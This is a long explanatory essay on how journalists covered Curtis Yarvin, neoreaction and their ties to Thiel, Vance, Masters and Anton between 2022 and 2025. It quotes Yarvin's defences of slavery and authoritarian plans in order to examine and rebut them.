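# Press coverage of Curtis Yarvin and the tech right, 2022–2025

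## Who is Curtis Yarvin, and what had the press said of him before 2022?

Curtis Yarvin, born in 1973, is an American programmer and blogger who believes that democracy has failed and that one ruler should run the United States the way a chief executive runs a company. For most of his writing career he had a small online following, and the few reporters who wrote about him mostly treated him as a curiosity. Between 2022 and 2025, large magazines and newspapers profiled and interviewed him, and came to describe him as an influence on people in the US government. Some critics think those journalists exaggerated the importance of a crank, while others think they noticed him, and the rich men around him, years too late.

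Yarvin graduated from Brown University in 1992, then dropped out of a computer science doctorate at Berkeley to join a tech company. In 2007 he started a blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. The posts are very long and full of jokes, and the editor of the blog's archive warns newcomers not to take everything in them literally. This has made him hard for reporters to quote, because a reader can answer almost any damning quotation by saying the journalist missed the irony.

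His other project was Urbit, a network in which people would run their own servers, which he began work on in 2002. In 2013 he co-founded a San Francisco company, Tlon, to build it, with money from the billionaire Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. The blog wound down as Urbit took up his time; emptywheel's *Introduction To Series On Curtis Yarvin* dates the blog from 2007 to 2014. He left Tlon in 2019, and in May 2020 he began a Substack newsletter, *Gray Mirror*, where he posted drafts of a book of the same name.

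### The ideas that later articles cite

"The Cathedral" is Yarvin's name for the universities and the prestige press, which he says hold the real power in America. He says nobody runs it and hardly anyone inside it believes it exists. James Pogue's Vanity Fair article *Inside the New Right, Where Peter Thiel Is Placing His Biggest Bets* (2022) explains the mechanism with Pogue himself as the example. A reporter who covers militias may think he is only telling important stories. But he wins assignments and attention by finding threats to the established order and describing them as alarmingly as he can, so he does more of it without an editor ever having to give him a political instruction. This theory makes Yarvin awkward to write about, because it predicts that the press will profile him with hostility.

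Yarvin concludes that conservatives waste their energy fighting over gay marriage or critical race theory, since they will lose as long as the same institutions decide what educated people think. He wants to replace the whole system of government. In the version he worked out on his blog, the state becomes a company whose shareholders can appoint and dismiss a CEO-monarch, who otherwise holds total power. Residents get no vote, but their protection is the right to leave. Yarvin imagined a "patchwork" of small states competing for them as firms compete for customers.

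In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed Yarvin for years, argues that the early posts were interesting speculation by someone who admitted how horrifying the dictatorships of the 20th century had been. Alexander thinks Yarvin later abandoned those views and embraced the populist strongman he had once warned against. If he is right, a quotation from the early posts may misrepresent what Yarvin came to believe.

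The slogan RAGE, short for "Retire All Government Employees", comes from a 2012 talk by Yarvin on how to "reboot" the US government. He told the audience that Americans who wanted to change their government would have to "get over their dictator phobia". In 2025, reporters compared the slogan with the staff cuts made by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

Yarvin also argued that white people have inherently higher IQs than black people. *Why Carlyle matters* (Unqualified Reservations, 2009) defends slavery at length, drawing on the work of the Victorian historian Thomas Carlyle. Yarvin argues that a good society enforces promises such as loans, and could equally enforce a contract in which a man sells himself to a master, with the state catching him if he runs away. He then extends the argument to slavery without consent, on the ground that everyone is born into obligations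 they never chose, to family and to government. He concludes that slavery is a natural relationship, comparable to marriage, whose abuses a humane person would reform.

On race, Yarvin writes in the post that European colonists discovered that "Africans tended to make good slaves and Indians did not", and he attributes the pattern at least partly to biological differences between groups. In the archive's copy, he presents the doctrine that some people are naturally suited to slavery as the view of Carlyle and Aristotle, and adds in parentheses that Africans' resistance to tropical disease does not morally justify enslaving them. The archive describes its ebook editions as "lightly edited", so readers in 2009 may have seen different wording. Yarvin also writes in his own voice that natural slaves exist "beyond question", if only because of brain damage, and that they thrive under personal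 guidance. He suggests handing long-term welfare recipients over to charities with power to compel them, and cheerfully calls this a step toward slavery.

Yarvin denies being a white nationalist. In an early post titled "Why I Am Not a White Nationalist", he nevertheless defended reading and linking to white nationalist writers and acknowledged that some of his readers seemed to be white nationalists. He told Pogue that he had written in a spirit of "open inquiry", which may explain why he wrote the posts but is not a retraction.

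The school of thought that grew up around the blog is called neoreaction, or NRx. It is also known as the Dark Enlightenment, the British philosopher Nick Land's phrase. Neoreaction opposes democracy and the idea that people are equal. The historian Joshua Tait, quoted in Commonweal, calls Yarvin its "founding theorist".

### The people around him

The same few people appear in nearly every article about Yarvin. The most important is Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible and has since become a large donor to Republican candidates. JD Vance wrote the memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*, worked at one of Thiel's investment firms, won a Senate seat in Ohio in 2022 and became vice president in 2025. Blake Masters was chief operating officer of Thiel's family office and ran for the Senate in Arizona. Pogue describes all three as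 Yarvin's friends, and puts Thiel's spending on groups supporting Vance and Masters at more than $10 million. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, invested in Tlon and has called Yarvin a friend. Michael Anton, a scholar of Machiavelli, was a spokesman for the National Security Council in Trump's first term and director of policy planning at the State Department in his second.

Reporters place these men in two overlapping groups. The New Right is a loose collection of nationalists, religious traditionalists, online writers and candidates whom journalists began to describe around 2021. Many of them meet at the National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon. In Pogue's account, they share little besides a wish to overthrow progress as liberals understand it. Some want the state to promote marriage and religion, while others are cryptocurrency investors. The tech right is a narrower group of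 Silicon Valley investors, founders and writers who moved to the right and, by 2024, had come to support Donald Trump.

The two groups want different things from the technology industry. Vance has called the big tech companies "enemies of Western civilization", and Pogue points out that many on the New Right hold views that ought to make Thiel their natural enemy. By Trump's second term the two groups disagreed openly, and New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* describes a rift between populists and "techno-oligarchs". Yarvin belongs to both groups. He drinks with the young nationalists at NatCon, and venture capitalists funded his company. This makes him convenient for journalists who want to explain either group, which may be partly why so many chose him.

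### Early coverage, 2013 to 2016

The technology press covered Yarvin first. In 2013 Klint Finley published "Geeks for Monarchy" in TechCrunch, a site that covers start-ups. The article, which a web forum reposted as *Rise of the Neo Reactionaries*, identified Moldbug as Yarvin. It traced the movement's name to the libertarian blogger Arnold Kling, who had called Yarvin a "neo-reactionary" in 2010, though Yarvin had used the word himself in 2008. The Progressive's *Trump's Army* later described Finley's article as a curious piece that might have been about a fantasy role-playing game. In 2014 Corey Pein warned about the movement and its following in Silicon Valley in The Baffler, a left-wing magazine.

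Before 2022, few people were alarmed by Yarvin. Persuasion's *The Red-Pill Pusher* recalls its author first hearing of him from the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat during Barack Obama's second term, and losing interest "within five minutes" because monarchism seemed so absurd. One exception was Boing Boing's *Forget the Tea Party* (2015), which recommended a long essay on neoreaction by a writer named MacDougald and passed on the suggestion that the movement "may be" an "early warning system" for a future anti-democratic right. That suggestion now looks prescient, but it was tentative, and the same post described the movement as a loose collection of factions that did not get along.

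Yarvin made the news in these years because of two programming conferences. In 2015 he was due to talk about Urbit at Strange Loop. MacIver's *Thoughts on Strangeloop and Moldbug* (2015) recounts that someone connected Yarvin with Moldbug, an argument broke out online, and the conference withdrew the invitation. The next year LambdaConf invited him. In a confidential email, later published as *LambdaConf-Yarvin Controversy*, its organisers told speakers that they needed help deciding what to do. They then kept him on the programme. John De Goes, the founder, explained that he did not want to set a precedent of discriminating against people for their beliefs, according to Boing Boing's *Should a programming conference host a reactionary weirdo?* (2016).

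Five speakers, several sponsors and two smaller events attached to the conference pulled out. Typelevel (2016), a group of programmers that ran one of those events, wrote that an invitation put Yarvin in "a position of prestige and tacit endorsement". A public statement against the decision opened with 99 signatures and had 348 by December, according to Anarchaserver's *Lambdaconf incident*. The far-right blogger Vox Day then incited supporters to build a wiki of the signers' personal information.

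In this small dispute among programmers, Typelevel was objecting to what critics now call platforming. It argued that giving someone a large audience lends the person's views some standing, whatever the host thinks of them. De Goes's reply had some force for a talk about servers, but it is harder to apply to a magazine interview, where the guest is invited for his politics.

### The Bannon report of February 2017

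Trump took office in January 2017 with Steve Bannon, the former head of Breitbart News, as chief strategist, and reporters wanted to know what Bannon read. In early February, Eliana Johnson and Eli Stokols of Politico named two bloggers, Yarvin and Anton, and three books, by the count of The New Republic's *Has Steve Bannon, the brains of the Trump White House, read more than three books?* More significantly, they reported, citing an unnamed source, that Yarvin had opened a line to the White House and was communicating with Bannon through an intermediary.

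Yarvin denied it to Dylan Matthews of Vox, and told another reporter that month that he had had no contact with Bannon. A later profile in Tablet describes him denying the rumours "sometimes playfully and at other times strenuously".

Other outlets repeated the story anyway. *Steve Bannon ‘connects network of white nationalists’ at the White House*, an article in The Independent, placed Yarvin in Bannon's network and stated as fact that he now had a line to the White House, crediting Politico only at the end of the sentence. It also gave a more dramatic account of his exclusion from a software conference, saying he had been "escorted" out, whereas MacIver (2015) wrote that an organiser had cancelled his invitation. Gray (2017) was more careful in The Atlantic. The summary of her article, *Behind the Internet's Anti-Democracy Movement*, said Bannon was "reportedly" a reader of neoreactionary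 theory, and the article explained the theory.

Bannon had probably read some Yarvin, and Tait's 2019 study accepted that he had read and admired the work. But the claim that Yarvin was in contact with the White House through an intermediary rested on one anonymous source. Nobody publicly identified the intermediary, and no later reporting confirmed the contact. A denial from Yarvin is weak evidence on its own, since by Tait's account he admits to lying to his readers, but the people making the claim had the burden of proof and did not meet it.

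No one showed that Yarvin had influenced what Bannon did. The two men disagreed about Trump's kind of politics. In 2016 Yarvin called Trump "a throwback from the past, not an omen of the future", a remark that Tablet quotes, and he thought mass rallies were a feeble imitation of a democratic energy already dead. Benjamin Teitelbaum, a scholar of the far right, complained on Oxford University Press's blog that attempts to tie Bannon to shocking thinkers become "games of six-degrees-of-separation". Teitelbaum was writing about Julius Evola, an Italian philosopher of the fascist era, but his complaint applies at least as well to Yarvin.

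Better evidence emerged eight months later, this time about Yarvin's ties to Thiel. In October 2017 Joseph Bernstein of BuzzFeed published a long investigation based on leaked emails of Milo Yiannopoulos, then a star writer at Breitbart. In an exchange that The Baffler's *The Moldbug Variations* reprinted, Yarvin told Yiannopoulos that he had been "coaching Thiel". He also wrote that he had watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house, and that Thiel was "fully enlightened". The emails are stronger evidence than Politico's anonymous source, and together with the Founders Fund money they make it hard to doubt that the two men knew each other. The coaching is less certain, because Yarvin was describing himself in private to someone he may have wanted to impress, and his claim does not show that Thiel took the advice. The emails do not corroborate the Bannon story either. Yarvin knew Yiannopoulos,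 who had worked with Bannon, but that does not establish that Yarvin had a channel to the White House.

There was less coverage after 2017, and some of it returned to the older tone. Yarvin complained that a reporter for Harper's had "ambushed" him at the 2019 NatCon. Pogue, who also writes for Harper's, says the resulting article made Yarvin out to be "a bit of a loon". Andrew Sullivan's 2017 essay for New York magazine, *The Reactionary Temptation*, had taken Yarvin more seriously, discussing him alongside Anton and presenting him as the writer who took reactionary thinking to its logical end.

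Yarvin's standing on the right began to show in public in 2021. Max Chafkin's biography of Thiel, *The Contrarian*, called Yarvin the "house political philosopher" of Thiel's network. Tucker Carlson had him on a Fox programme to talk about Afghanistan and the Cathedral. That September Vance, by then a Senate candidate, cited him on a conservative podcast. *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?* (Prokop, 2022), a Vox profile published a year later, opens with that appearance.

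## What did the reporters of 2022 find?

Vanity Fair published James Pogue's *Inside the New Right, Where Peter Thiel Is Placing His Biggest Bets* on 20 April 2022, two weeks before Vance won Ohio's Republican Senate primary. The article went viral. Jeff Bezos and the journalist Glenn Greenwald drew attention to it on Twitter, according to the notes for a podcast interview with Pogue, Wake Island's *Illuminating the New American Right with James Pogue* (2022). Even Max Read borrowed Pogue's summary of Yarvin's ideas in a later post questioning Yarvin's influence.

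Earlier reporters had worked mostly from blog posts, leaked emails and one anonymous source. Pogue spent several days around Yarvin and Vance at a conference hotel and witnessed much of what he reported.

### How Pogue got in

Pogue had spent years writing about militias in the rural West. In July 2021, when Vance barely registered in the polls, Pogue met him for the first time at a diner near Cincinnati, where both had grown up. Pogue then wrote a critical article about him for a conservative magazine and assumed they would not speak again. Vance emailed the same morning to say he was a bit "pained" but would like to talk more.

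That autumn Pogue went to NatCon in Orlando. Amanda Milius, a film director who had worked in Trump's State Department, took him to parties and told suspicious guests that he was there to profile her. He reached Yarvin through a mutual friend, a journalist who once withdrew his own magazine article about Yarvin because, according to Yarvin, the editors wanted him to call Yarvin evil. Yarvin asked his girlfriend, Lydia Laurenson, to vet Pogue before he would talk to him.

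The usual worry about access reporting applies here. Yarvin and Vance talked to Pogue because they thought he might be fair to them, and they could have stopped at any time. But the access did establish that the two men knew each other socially. Pogue reports that Yarvin and Laurenson left one evening for a private dinner with Vance, and that on the last morning he found Vance and Yarvin outside the hotel waiting for their cars. In 2017 Politico had needed an unnamed intermediary to connect Yarvin to anyone in power, whereas Pogue, a named reporter, had seen him with a man who might soon be a senator. His reporting doesn't show much about who was persuading whom.

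### Thiel's money and Masters's slogan

Thiel helped pay for NatCon and gave its opening address. Pogue's figure for his spending on the two Senate candidates, more than $10 million, is low. The Hill's *Peter Thiel flexes financial muscle ahead of 2022* reported two gifts of $10 million, one to a super PAC (a group that can spend without limit on a campaign) for each man. They were believed to be the largest gifts ever made to outside groups backing Senate candidates. By October, Chris Lehmann put the figure at $15 million for each candidate in The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley*.

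The donations are the best-documented part of the story, but they are weak evidence of Yarvin's influence. Vance and Masters had both worked for Thiel, who had plenty of reason to back them even if none of the three had read Yarvin's blog, *Unqualified Reservations*. The Conversation reported that Yarvin himself gave Masters's campaign $5,800, the legal maximum for an individual.

A few weeks after NatCon, Pogue drove to Tucson to see Masters campaign. They went to a meeting in a retirement community, where a few dozen people asked about the supposedly stolen 2020 election, the border wall and vaccine mandates. One man asked how Masters would drain the swamp. Masters gave Pogue a sly look and said that a friend had an acronym, RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees", and the crowd cheered.

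It is easy to read too much into this scene. Masters did not tell the crowd who the friend was, or that the friend saw RAGE as a first step towards monarchy. The crowd was cheering for sacking bureaucrats, an idea Republican crowds have liked for decades. The scene does show that Masters knew the source, enjoyed the private joke, and thought the slogan would work on people who had never heard of Yarvin.

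Better evidence about Masters came out in October, when Prokop reported in Vox that a friend had asked Masters for book club suggestions roughly a decade earlier, when he was a law student at Stanford. Masters had sent a link to Yarvin's posts arguing for replacing the US government with a monarchy, so he was reading Yarvin long before it could help him win votes. As a candidate, he kept some distance from Yarvin, telling NBC that he had "a different prescription" and believed in the Constitution.

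### What Vance said on the podcast

On the last night of NatCon, after giving a speech titled "The Universities Are the Enemy", Vance sat down with Pogue in the bar and asked him to turn off his recorder. Pogue agreed, "with regret". He could not print what he heard, but he realised Vance had already said much the same in public. So he instead quoted Vance's September 2021 podcast interview with Jack Murphy, the head of a men's group.

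Murphy asked how to rip out the country's leadership class. In Pogue's transcript, Vance answers that "this guy Curtis Yarvin" has written about these things. One option, Vance says, is to wait for the system to collapse and preserve what can be preserved, but he finds that too pessimistic. He would rather "seize the institutions of the left" and carry out a purge like the one that removed Saddam Hussein's party from the Iraqi state. He predicts that Trump will run again in 2024, and says Trump should fire every mid-level civil servant and "replace them with our people". When the courts try to stop him, Vance says, Trump should answer as Andrew Jackson did: "The chief justice has made his ruling. Now let him enforce it."

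Pogue called this "essentially" a description of a coup. The word fits the advice to ignore the Supreme Court much better than the advice to fire officials. Presidents and Congress can argue about who may fire whom, and Trump had already tried to loosen the rules by executive order in late 2020. But a president who ignores the Supreme Court is claiming that no court can bind him. Vance expected a legal challenge, telling Murphy that Trump "will be taken to court".

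It is harder to say how much of this came from Yarvin. WBUR's *JD Vance and the rise of the 'New Right'* (2024) broadcast a different cut of the same passage. In that cut, the mention of Yarvin leads into the idea of eliminating the administrative state, the permanent agencies that write and enforce most federal rules. Vance says he is "sympathetic to that project", then offers "another option", seizing the agencies "for our own purposes". He does not say in either cut that his advice to Trump comes from Yarvin.

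Vance and Yarvin differ on the civil service. Yarvin told Michael Anton that a new president should not try to control the agencies through appointments but should defund them, so that they "totally cease to exist". He despises half-measures such as filling them with loyalists. The two are much closer on the courts, because Yarvin has also suggested that a president treat Supreme Court rulings as advisory. It seems that Vance had absorbed Yarvin's view that elections cannot change the government, and at least found his contempt for judicial limits congenial, but wanted to take control of the agencies rather than abolish them.

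Mother Jones' *J.D. Vance Appeared With Podcaster Who Once Said “Feminists Need Rape”* (2022) covered the same interview in detail that August without mentioning Yarvin. It described the purge, the Jackson line and Vance's admiration for Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian leader. Its writer associated the attack on the administrative state with Steve Bannon. The article still included everything alarming in the interview. Yarvin's name makes Vance's remarks stranger and gives them an intellectual pedigree, but a voter worried about what Vance might do in office would not need it.

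### How far Pogue took the claim

Pogue was more careful about Yarvin's influence than many people who later cited his reporting. He wrote that Yarvin's ideas, "or at least ideas in conversation with his", had become foundational to a political and cultural scene. His qualification leaves open the possibility that Vance, Masters and the rest had reached similar conclusions from other books, or from watching Trump's first term, and used Yarvin's vocabulary to express them.

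Max Chafkin's biography had called Vance and Masters "extensions" of Thiel. Pogue thought this only partly true, and wrote that it would be "just as accurate" to say that the New Right had influenced Thiel. When he asked about "Thielbucks", the money that podcasters joked about receiving, Masters told him, "We fund some stuff", but denied that they were paying for "an army of meme posters".

Some of Pogue's interviews count against the idea that Yarvin led a disciplined movement. Honor Levy, a young New York writer who was friendly with Yarvin and had hosted him on her podcast, summed up his theory as "the Cathedral and blah blah" and had never heard of Vance or Masters. At NatCon, a Der Spiegel correspondent who had just interviewed Yarvin asked Pogue to explain Yarvin's philosophy, and was surprised to learn that Yarvin wanted a king. If a reporter could interview Yarvin and miss his monarchism,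 some of his admirers in the bar may well have missed it too.

Pogue also admitted that, by Yarvin's theory of the press, he had a professional interest in alarming his readers. Hardly anyone he met at NatCon believed he could write a fair article. The admission was honest, and it gave readers a reason to discount his more alarming passages. The article's reception was slight evidence against the theory, since the angriest complaint was that Pogue had been too nice.

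### The other articles of 2022

Jacob Siegel's profile in Tablet came out on 31 March, three weeks before Pogue's article, and has the fullest account of Yarvin's life. His father was a diplomat and his paternal grandparents were communists. He skipped three grades, started high school at 11 and entered college at 15. As a teenager he loved Usenet, an early network of discussion boards used mainly by engineers. In 1993 America Online let the general public in. Yarvin described the old users to Siegel as a "de facto aristocracy that didn't know it was an aristocracy", a view that seems to anticipate his later politics.

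Siegel had corresponded with Yarvin on and off since 2017, when Yarvin emailed him out of the blue to call him a "fake writer", and Siegel was half persuaded by his ideas. He thought the sudden reversals of expert opinion during the Covid pandemic looked very much like the Cathedral at work. He concluded of the theory, "Either you see it, or you don't," though that is a poor test of whether the Cathedral exists. Corey Pein, who had written about Yarvin for The Baffler in 2014, raised an obvious objection when he spoke to The Nation. If the universities, the press and the bureaucracy are so powerful, he asked, why were they still debating whether to charge Trump over January 6? Siegel's own criticism was that Yarvin designed systems beautifully but left no place in them for human beings.

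Michelle Goldberg answered Pogue within days in a New York Times column about reactionary chic, which The Irish Times reprinted. Pogue had written that New Right politics had become "quietly edgy and cool" in Miami, Austin and downtown Manhattan. Goldberg suspected he had overstated this but thought the energy was real, and she compared the New Right to the young conservatives of the Reagan years, who had also enjoyed scandalising the campus left. She predicted the glamour would last only while the right was out of power nationally.

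Andrew Prokop's Vox article followed on 24 October, two weeks before the midterm elections. Prokop read widely in Yarvin's work and interviewed him for nearly two and a half hours, after agreeing to read or skim three books that Yarvin assigned. He added an account of Yarvin's plan, in which a candidate would campaign openly on taking absolute power. Once in office, the president would pension off the civil service, use the Federal Reserve to fund a replacement without Congress, and ignore the courts. A "Trump app" would tell supporters whom to vote for in every congressional primary, so that Congress would never impeach the president. The app would later summon them into the streets. The president would take command of all police forces, and Harvard and the New York Times would have to close by April.

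As Prokop said, the programme is far more extreme than anything Vance or Masters had proposed. He thought it "unclear" how many powerful people took Yarvin literally, though many took him seriously. He saw a nearer danger in Schedule F, an executive order Trump issued in 2020 that would have let a president replace as many as 50,000 officials. Trump's advisers were working on how to use it in a second term, and Prokop called such ideas "Yarvin-lite". Yet Yarvin regarded even Schedule F as a doomed half-measure. The order also predates Vance's podcast by about a year, so Vance could have picked up the idea of mass firings from Trump's circle.

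Lehmann's article in The Nation was largely an attack on Prokop's. He objected that Prokop had given Yarvin's racism one short paragraph and then let him call racism "despicable" in reply. Lehmann was right about this, and Prokop also described the Carlyle post, which defends slavery, very mildly as being about "historical thought about slavery". Lehmann was less fair in accusing Prokop of letting Yarvin's denial replace any real discussion of fascism. Prokop had quoted the writer John Ganz calling the proposals the product of a fascist imagination, and had himself said that Yarvin's plan for the police amounted to a police state. Lehmann also wrote that both candidates endorsed RAGE, which blurs the difference between Vance's plan and Yarvin's.

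### Was Pogue too kind, and did he make them bigger?

*Meet the New Right*, in the newsletter Today in Tabs, called Pogue's portrait "irresponsibly gauzy and sympathetic". It accused him of presenting fascism as cool and never pointing out where such movements lead. Much of this criticism is unfair. Pogue called Vance's plan a coup. He reported that he saw no Black person under 50 at NatCon, quoted another journalist calling the New Right a white supremacist project, and noted that these critics of American dystopia never brought up prisons or policing. He also described remarks in which Yarvin faulted Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who murdered 77 people, for being ineffective rather than for killing.

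One of the complaints is justified. Masters told Pogue that victory would mean "families and meaningful work", and Pogue commented that pretty much anyone could agree with that. Today in Tabs asked which families, and Pogue should have put that question to Masters. Its writer also set Pogue's explanation of RAGE directly beside the scene of the cheering crowd in Arizona. The two are thousands of words apart in Pogue's article, and a reader could easily forget what the acronym meant before reaching the second.

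The Intercept's *The New New Right Was Forged in Greed and White Backlash* called the reporting thorough and thoughtful, but warned that coverage like this might give a "ragtag cohort" more power than it would otherwise have. The cohort was small. Ian Ward, who covers the right for Politico, told WBUR in 2024 that the core of the New Right was 100 or 200 people. Samuel Goldman, a political scientist, wrote in The Week's *The new right isn't conservative. They don't want to be* that the movement's revolutionary instincts had limited appeal, and that Vance and Masters were campaigning mostly on familiar culture-war themes. Masters had more or less admitted this to Pogue, complaining that two minutes on Fox News left no room for anything else. Vanity Fair's packaging also exaggerated. Bettencourt (2022), in *Unradical Radicals*, quoted the May issue's subheading, which described these people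 as "ready to burn it down", and replied that they only say so to get attention.

Thiel had spent heavily on both Vance and Masters, but only Vance won in November. Smyth (2022), in *J.D. Vance wins Senate race in Ohio*, credited a last-minute push by Trump with helping him, and Pogue had earlier attributed his rise in the primary polls partly to regular invitations from Tucker Carlson. Masters, who had been recommending Yarvin since law school, lost to the Democratic incumbent, Mark Kelly, as Cooper (2022) reported for the Associated Press. None of this suggests that a magazine article made Vance a senator, or that Yarvin's ideas won or lost votes. But Vance's victory makes it hard to argue that Pogue should have ignored these people, because one of them now had a seat in the Senate. The Intercept's warning applies better to Yarvin, who held no office, ran no organisation, and whose standing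 depended almost entirely on who read and talked about him.

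## How did the coverage change as Trump returned to power?

After Trump picked Vance as his running mate in July 2024, Vance's reading habits became national news. Within days, The Spectator's *JD Vance has some weird influences* (2024) suggested he might be the first vice president to take his ideas from the "extremely online" New Right, and referred readers back to Pogue's article.

Gil Duran, a journalist who had once worked in politics, was more alarmed. His article *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas*, published in The New Republic that month, opens with a 2008 post in which Yarvin suggested turning people who were "not productive" into biodiesel for San Francisco's buses. The biodiesel was a joke, but Duran also quotes the proposal that followed, which reads less like one: permanent solitary confinement, with a virtual-reality headset to keep the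 prisoners sane. Duran had "little doubt" that Vance would bring Yarvin's ideas to the White House, in a passage that Freethought Blogs' *Shall we get ahead of the cycle with the next JD Vance* (2024) picked up.

WBUR hosted Duran and Ian Ward of Politico on 1 August. Ward objected that Vance cites such thinkers partly to show the New Right that he belongs to it. Duran replied that there was a concrete plan, and named Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for a second Trump term. Project 2025 did show that there was a plan, but it was weak evidence about Yarvin because he didn't write it.

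In October, *How Tech Billionaires Became the GOP's New Donor Class*, a long New York Times Magazine article by Mahler, Mac and Schleifer, opened with a dinner at a Palm Beach estate where about 20 rich donors talked about helping Trump win. It also put Yarvin at the centre of a group of provocative thinkers whom Thiel had encouraged. In the newsletter post *NYT on the tech billionaire plot against democracy*, Duran welcomed the article as confirmation of a plan to "end democracy as we know it". The magazine's subheading made a much smaller claim, describing "a shadow campaign to put Donald Trump back in office".

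Some coverage also made Silicon Valley sound more Trumpist than it was, although the tech right was a small number of very rich people. In The New York Review of Books, Ben Tarnoff pointed out that Joe Biden had won Santa Clara County, a rough stand-in for the Valley, with more than 72 percent of the vote in 2020. Eight of the top twenty contributors to Biden's 2024 campaign also came from there.

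### The Guardian and the American Caesar

After Trump won, Yarvin became a main subject of the coverage. In *He’s anti-democracy and pro-Trump* (The Guardian, 21 December 2024), Jason Wilson called him a "serious intellectual influence" on key figures in the coming administration. Wilson relied heavily on a May 2021 podcast in which Yarvin and Michael Anton discussed how an American Caesar might take power.

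Anton had already defined Caesarism in his 2020 book, *The Stakes*, as one-man rule "halfway … between monarchy and tyranny". In the book's account, a tyrant overthrows a government that works, whereas a Caesar takes over after constitutional rule has broken down, and necessity makes his rule partly legitimate. On the podcast, Anton told Yarvin that he was "essentially advocating" for someone to win power lawfully and then exercise it unlawfully. Yarvin disagreed that it would be unlawful. Raw Story's *'Be a Caesar'* reports him saying that the president would simply declare a state of emergency in the inaugural address.

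Prokop's Vox profile had already described most of this plan in 2022. But Trump had just chosen Anton for a senior job at the State Department, which was a good reason to publish the conversation again. Still, the conversation is weaker evidence about Anton than about Yarvin, because in the sentence reporters like to quote, Anton is describing Yarvin's position rather than his own.

Wilson's other evidence was that the actions of Trump and his allies resembled Yarvin's strategy. His opening, which Brewminate republished, listed Trump's legal moves against media critics, Musk's promises to cut spending, and the pressure Trump's supporters were putting on Republican lawmakers who doubted his nominees. All of these do resemble parts of the strategy, but politicians also cut budgets and punish disloyal colleagues without his influence. One of Wilson's own interviewees, the extremism researcher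 Robert Evans, said that Yarvin "didn’t fall out of a coconut tree", and that the right had been complaining about the media and the universities for decades.

### The New York Times interview

On 18 January 2025, two days before the inauguration, the New York Times published David Marchese's interview, *Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy Is Done. Powerful Conservatives Are Listening* (2025), as a podcast and as an edited transcript in the magazine. Marchese said he had known of Yarvin for years and had thought his ideas too fringe to take seriously, but changed his mind because Vance, Anton and Andreessen were paying attention. He also warned that many people hear Yarvin's historical claims as cherry-picking and "just plain inaccuracy".

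Marchese began by asking why democracy was so bad and why a dictator would be better. Yarvin answered with the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who, he said, used his first inaugural address to tell Congress to give him absolute power or he would take it, and then took it. As proof, Yarvin described a 1933 cabinet meeting, recorded in Interior Secretary Harold Ickes's diary, at which Roosevelt went through the labor secretary's list of building projects and harshly criticized it. Yarvin concluded that Americans, who revere Roosevelt, have already had a national chief executive and liked it.

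Marchese said questioning Yarvin was like asking what he had eaten for breakfast and hearing about the dawn of man, "when cereals were first cultivated". "I'm doing a Putin," Yarvin admitted. When Marchese repeated the question, Yarvin said that democracy was "very weak" rather than bad, because mass immigration continues even though large majorities oppose it.

Later Marchese asked why a strongman would make people's lives better. Yarvin told him to look around the room for things made by monarchies, by which he meant companies. He argued that Apple is a monarchy and makes good laptops, and that nobody would want a laptop from a "California Department of Computing". He added that the Times was a hereditary monarchy. Marchese told him that the background was "obfuscating rather than illuminating" and asked for more direct answers.

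In a second conversation, Marchese objected that most start-ups fail and that a company doesn't have a government's duties to its citizens. Yarvin replied that a Fortune 500 chief executive picked at random would run Washington far better than the people there now. He said that a company's real aim is to raise the value of its assets, and that a king likewise wants his country to thrive, so he feels an obligation to his subjects a little like a parent's.

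The analogy is weakest here, and Marchese could have pushed harder. A company that wants to raise its share price gets rid of workers who cost more than they bring in. A state run on the same principle would have to decide what to do with citizens like that, a problem Yarvin tried to solve in a 2008 post with virtual-reality headsets. Marchese had mentioned that post earlier, saying he hoped it was satire, but he didn't connect it to the argument about companies.

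Marchese pressed Yarvin much harder on race. He read out three passages, including one in which Yarvin wrote that it was hard to argue the Civil War had made anyone's life more pleasant, even that of freed slaves. Yarvin recommended reading slave narratives and said that conditions for Black Southerners were at their worst between 1865 and 1875. Marchese, who said he couldn't believe he was arguing this, answered that other slave narratives describe horrible brutality and that people had to go through abolition to be free.

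Marchese struggled on points of fact. Yarvin claimed that Europe had seen nothing like the violence of the 20th century in the 750 years before 1750. Marchese offered Tamerlane as a counterexample, a poor one because he wasn't in Europe, and then the massacre of the Huguenots, the French Protestants. "There was no massacre of Huguenots," Yarvin replied, saying Marchese was thinking of the Albigensians, a medieval sect. Marchese was right, because Catholics killed thousands of Huguenots in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572. But he didn't press the point, and soon said that the historical references were making his head hurt.

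### Should the Times have run it?

Four days later, the Times columnist Jamelle Bouie checked the first claim in Yarvin's first answer, that Roosevelt had threatened to seize power in his inaugural address. Bouie's column, *The Dubious History of America's Most Famous Monarchist*, which ZNetwork republished, showed that reading the speech was enough to disprove the claim. Roosevelt said that if Congress failed to act he would ask it for "broad executive power", and he promised to stay within his constitutional authority.

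Bouie also rejected the claim that Black Americans were worse off after slavery. He wrote that however poor they were, they now owned their bodies and could keep their children, and that only someone who judges life by income per head could call that a decline.

He objected to the Apple example because the company's chief executive can be fired by the board and doesn't make laptops alone. The second point is fair, but the first does little to weaken Yarvin's scheme, which also has a board that can dismiss the ruler. The harder question is how a board would dismiss someone who commands an army. Ava Kofman later reported in The New Yorker that Yarvin would give board members cryptographic keys that could switch off every weapon the government owns. A dictator would have a strong reason to get rid of those keys immediately.

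In *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner objected to the interview's format, complaining that the Times had printed 4,000 words of Yarvin alongside "very flattering black-and-white profile photos". He thought nearly everything in the interview was wrong. For example, he rejected the idea that presidents are powerless, because Congress has been handing power to the executive branch for half a century. Drezner wrote that if the reason for the interview was Yarvin's powerful readers, he would rather know exactly which of Yarvin's ideas Andreessen and Vance agree with, and why. A blog post named after the interview, *Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy is Done*, called it "far softer than it should have been" and lacking in fact-checking, but still considered it reasonable to put a spotlight on Yarvin.

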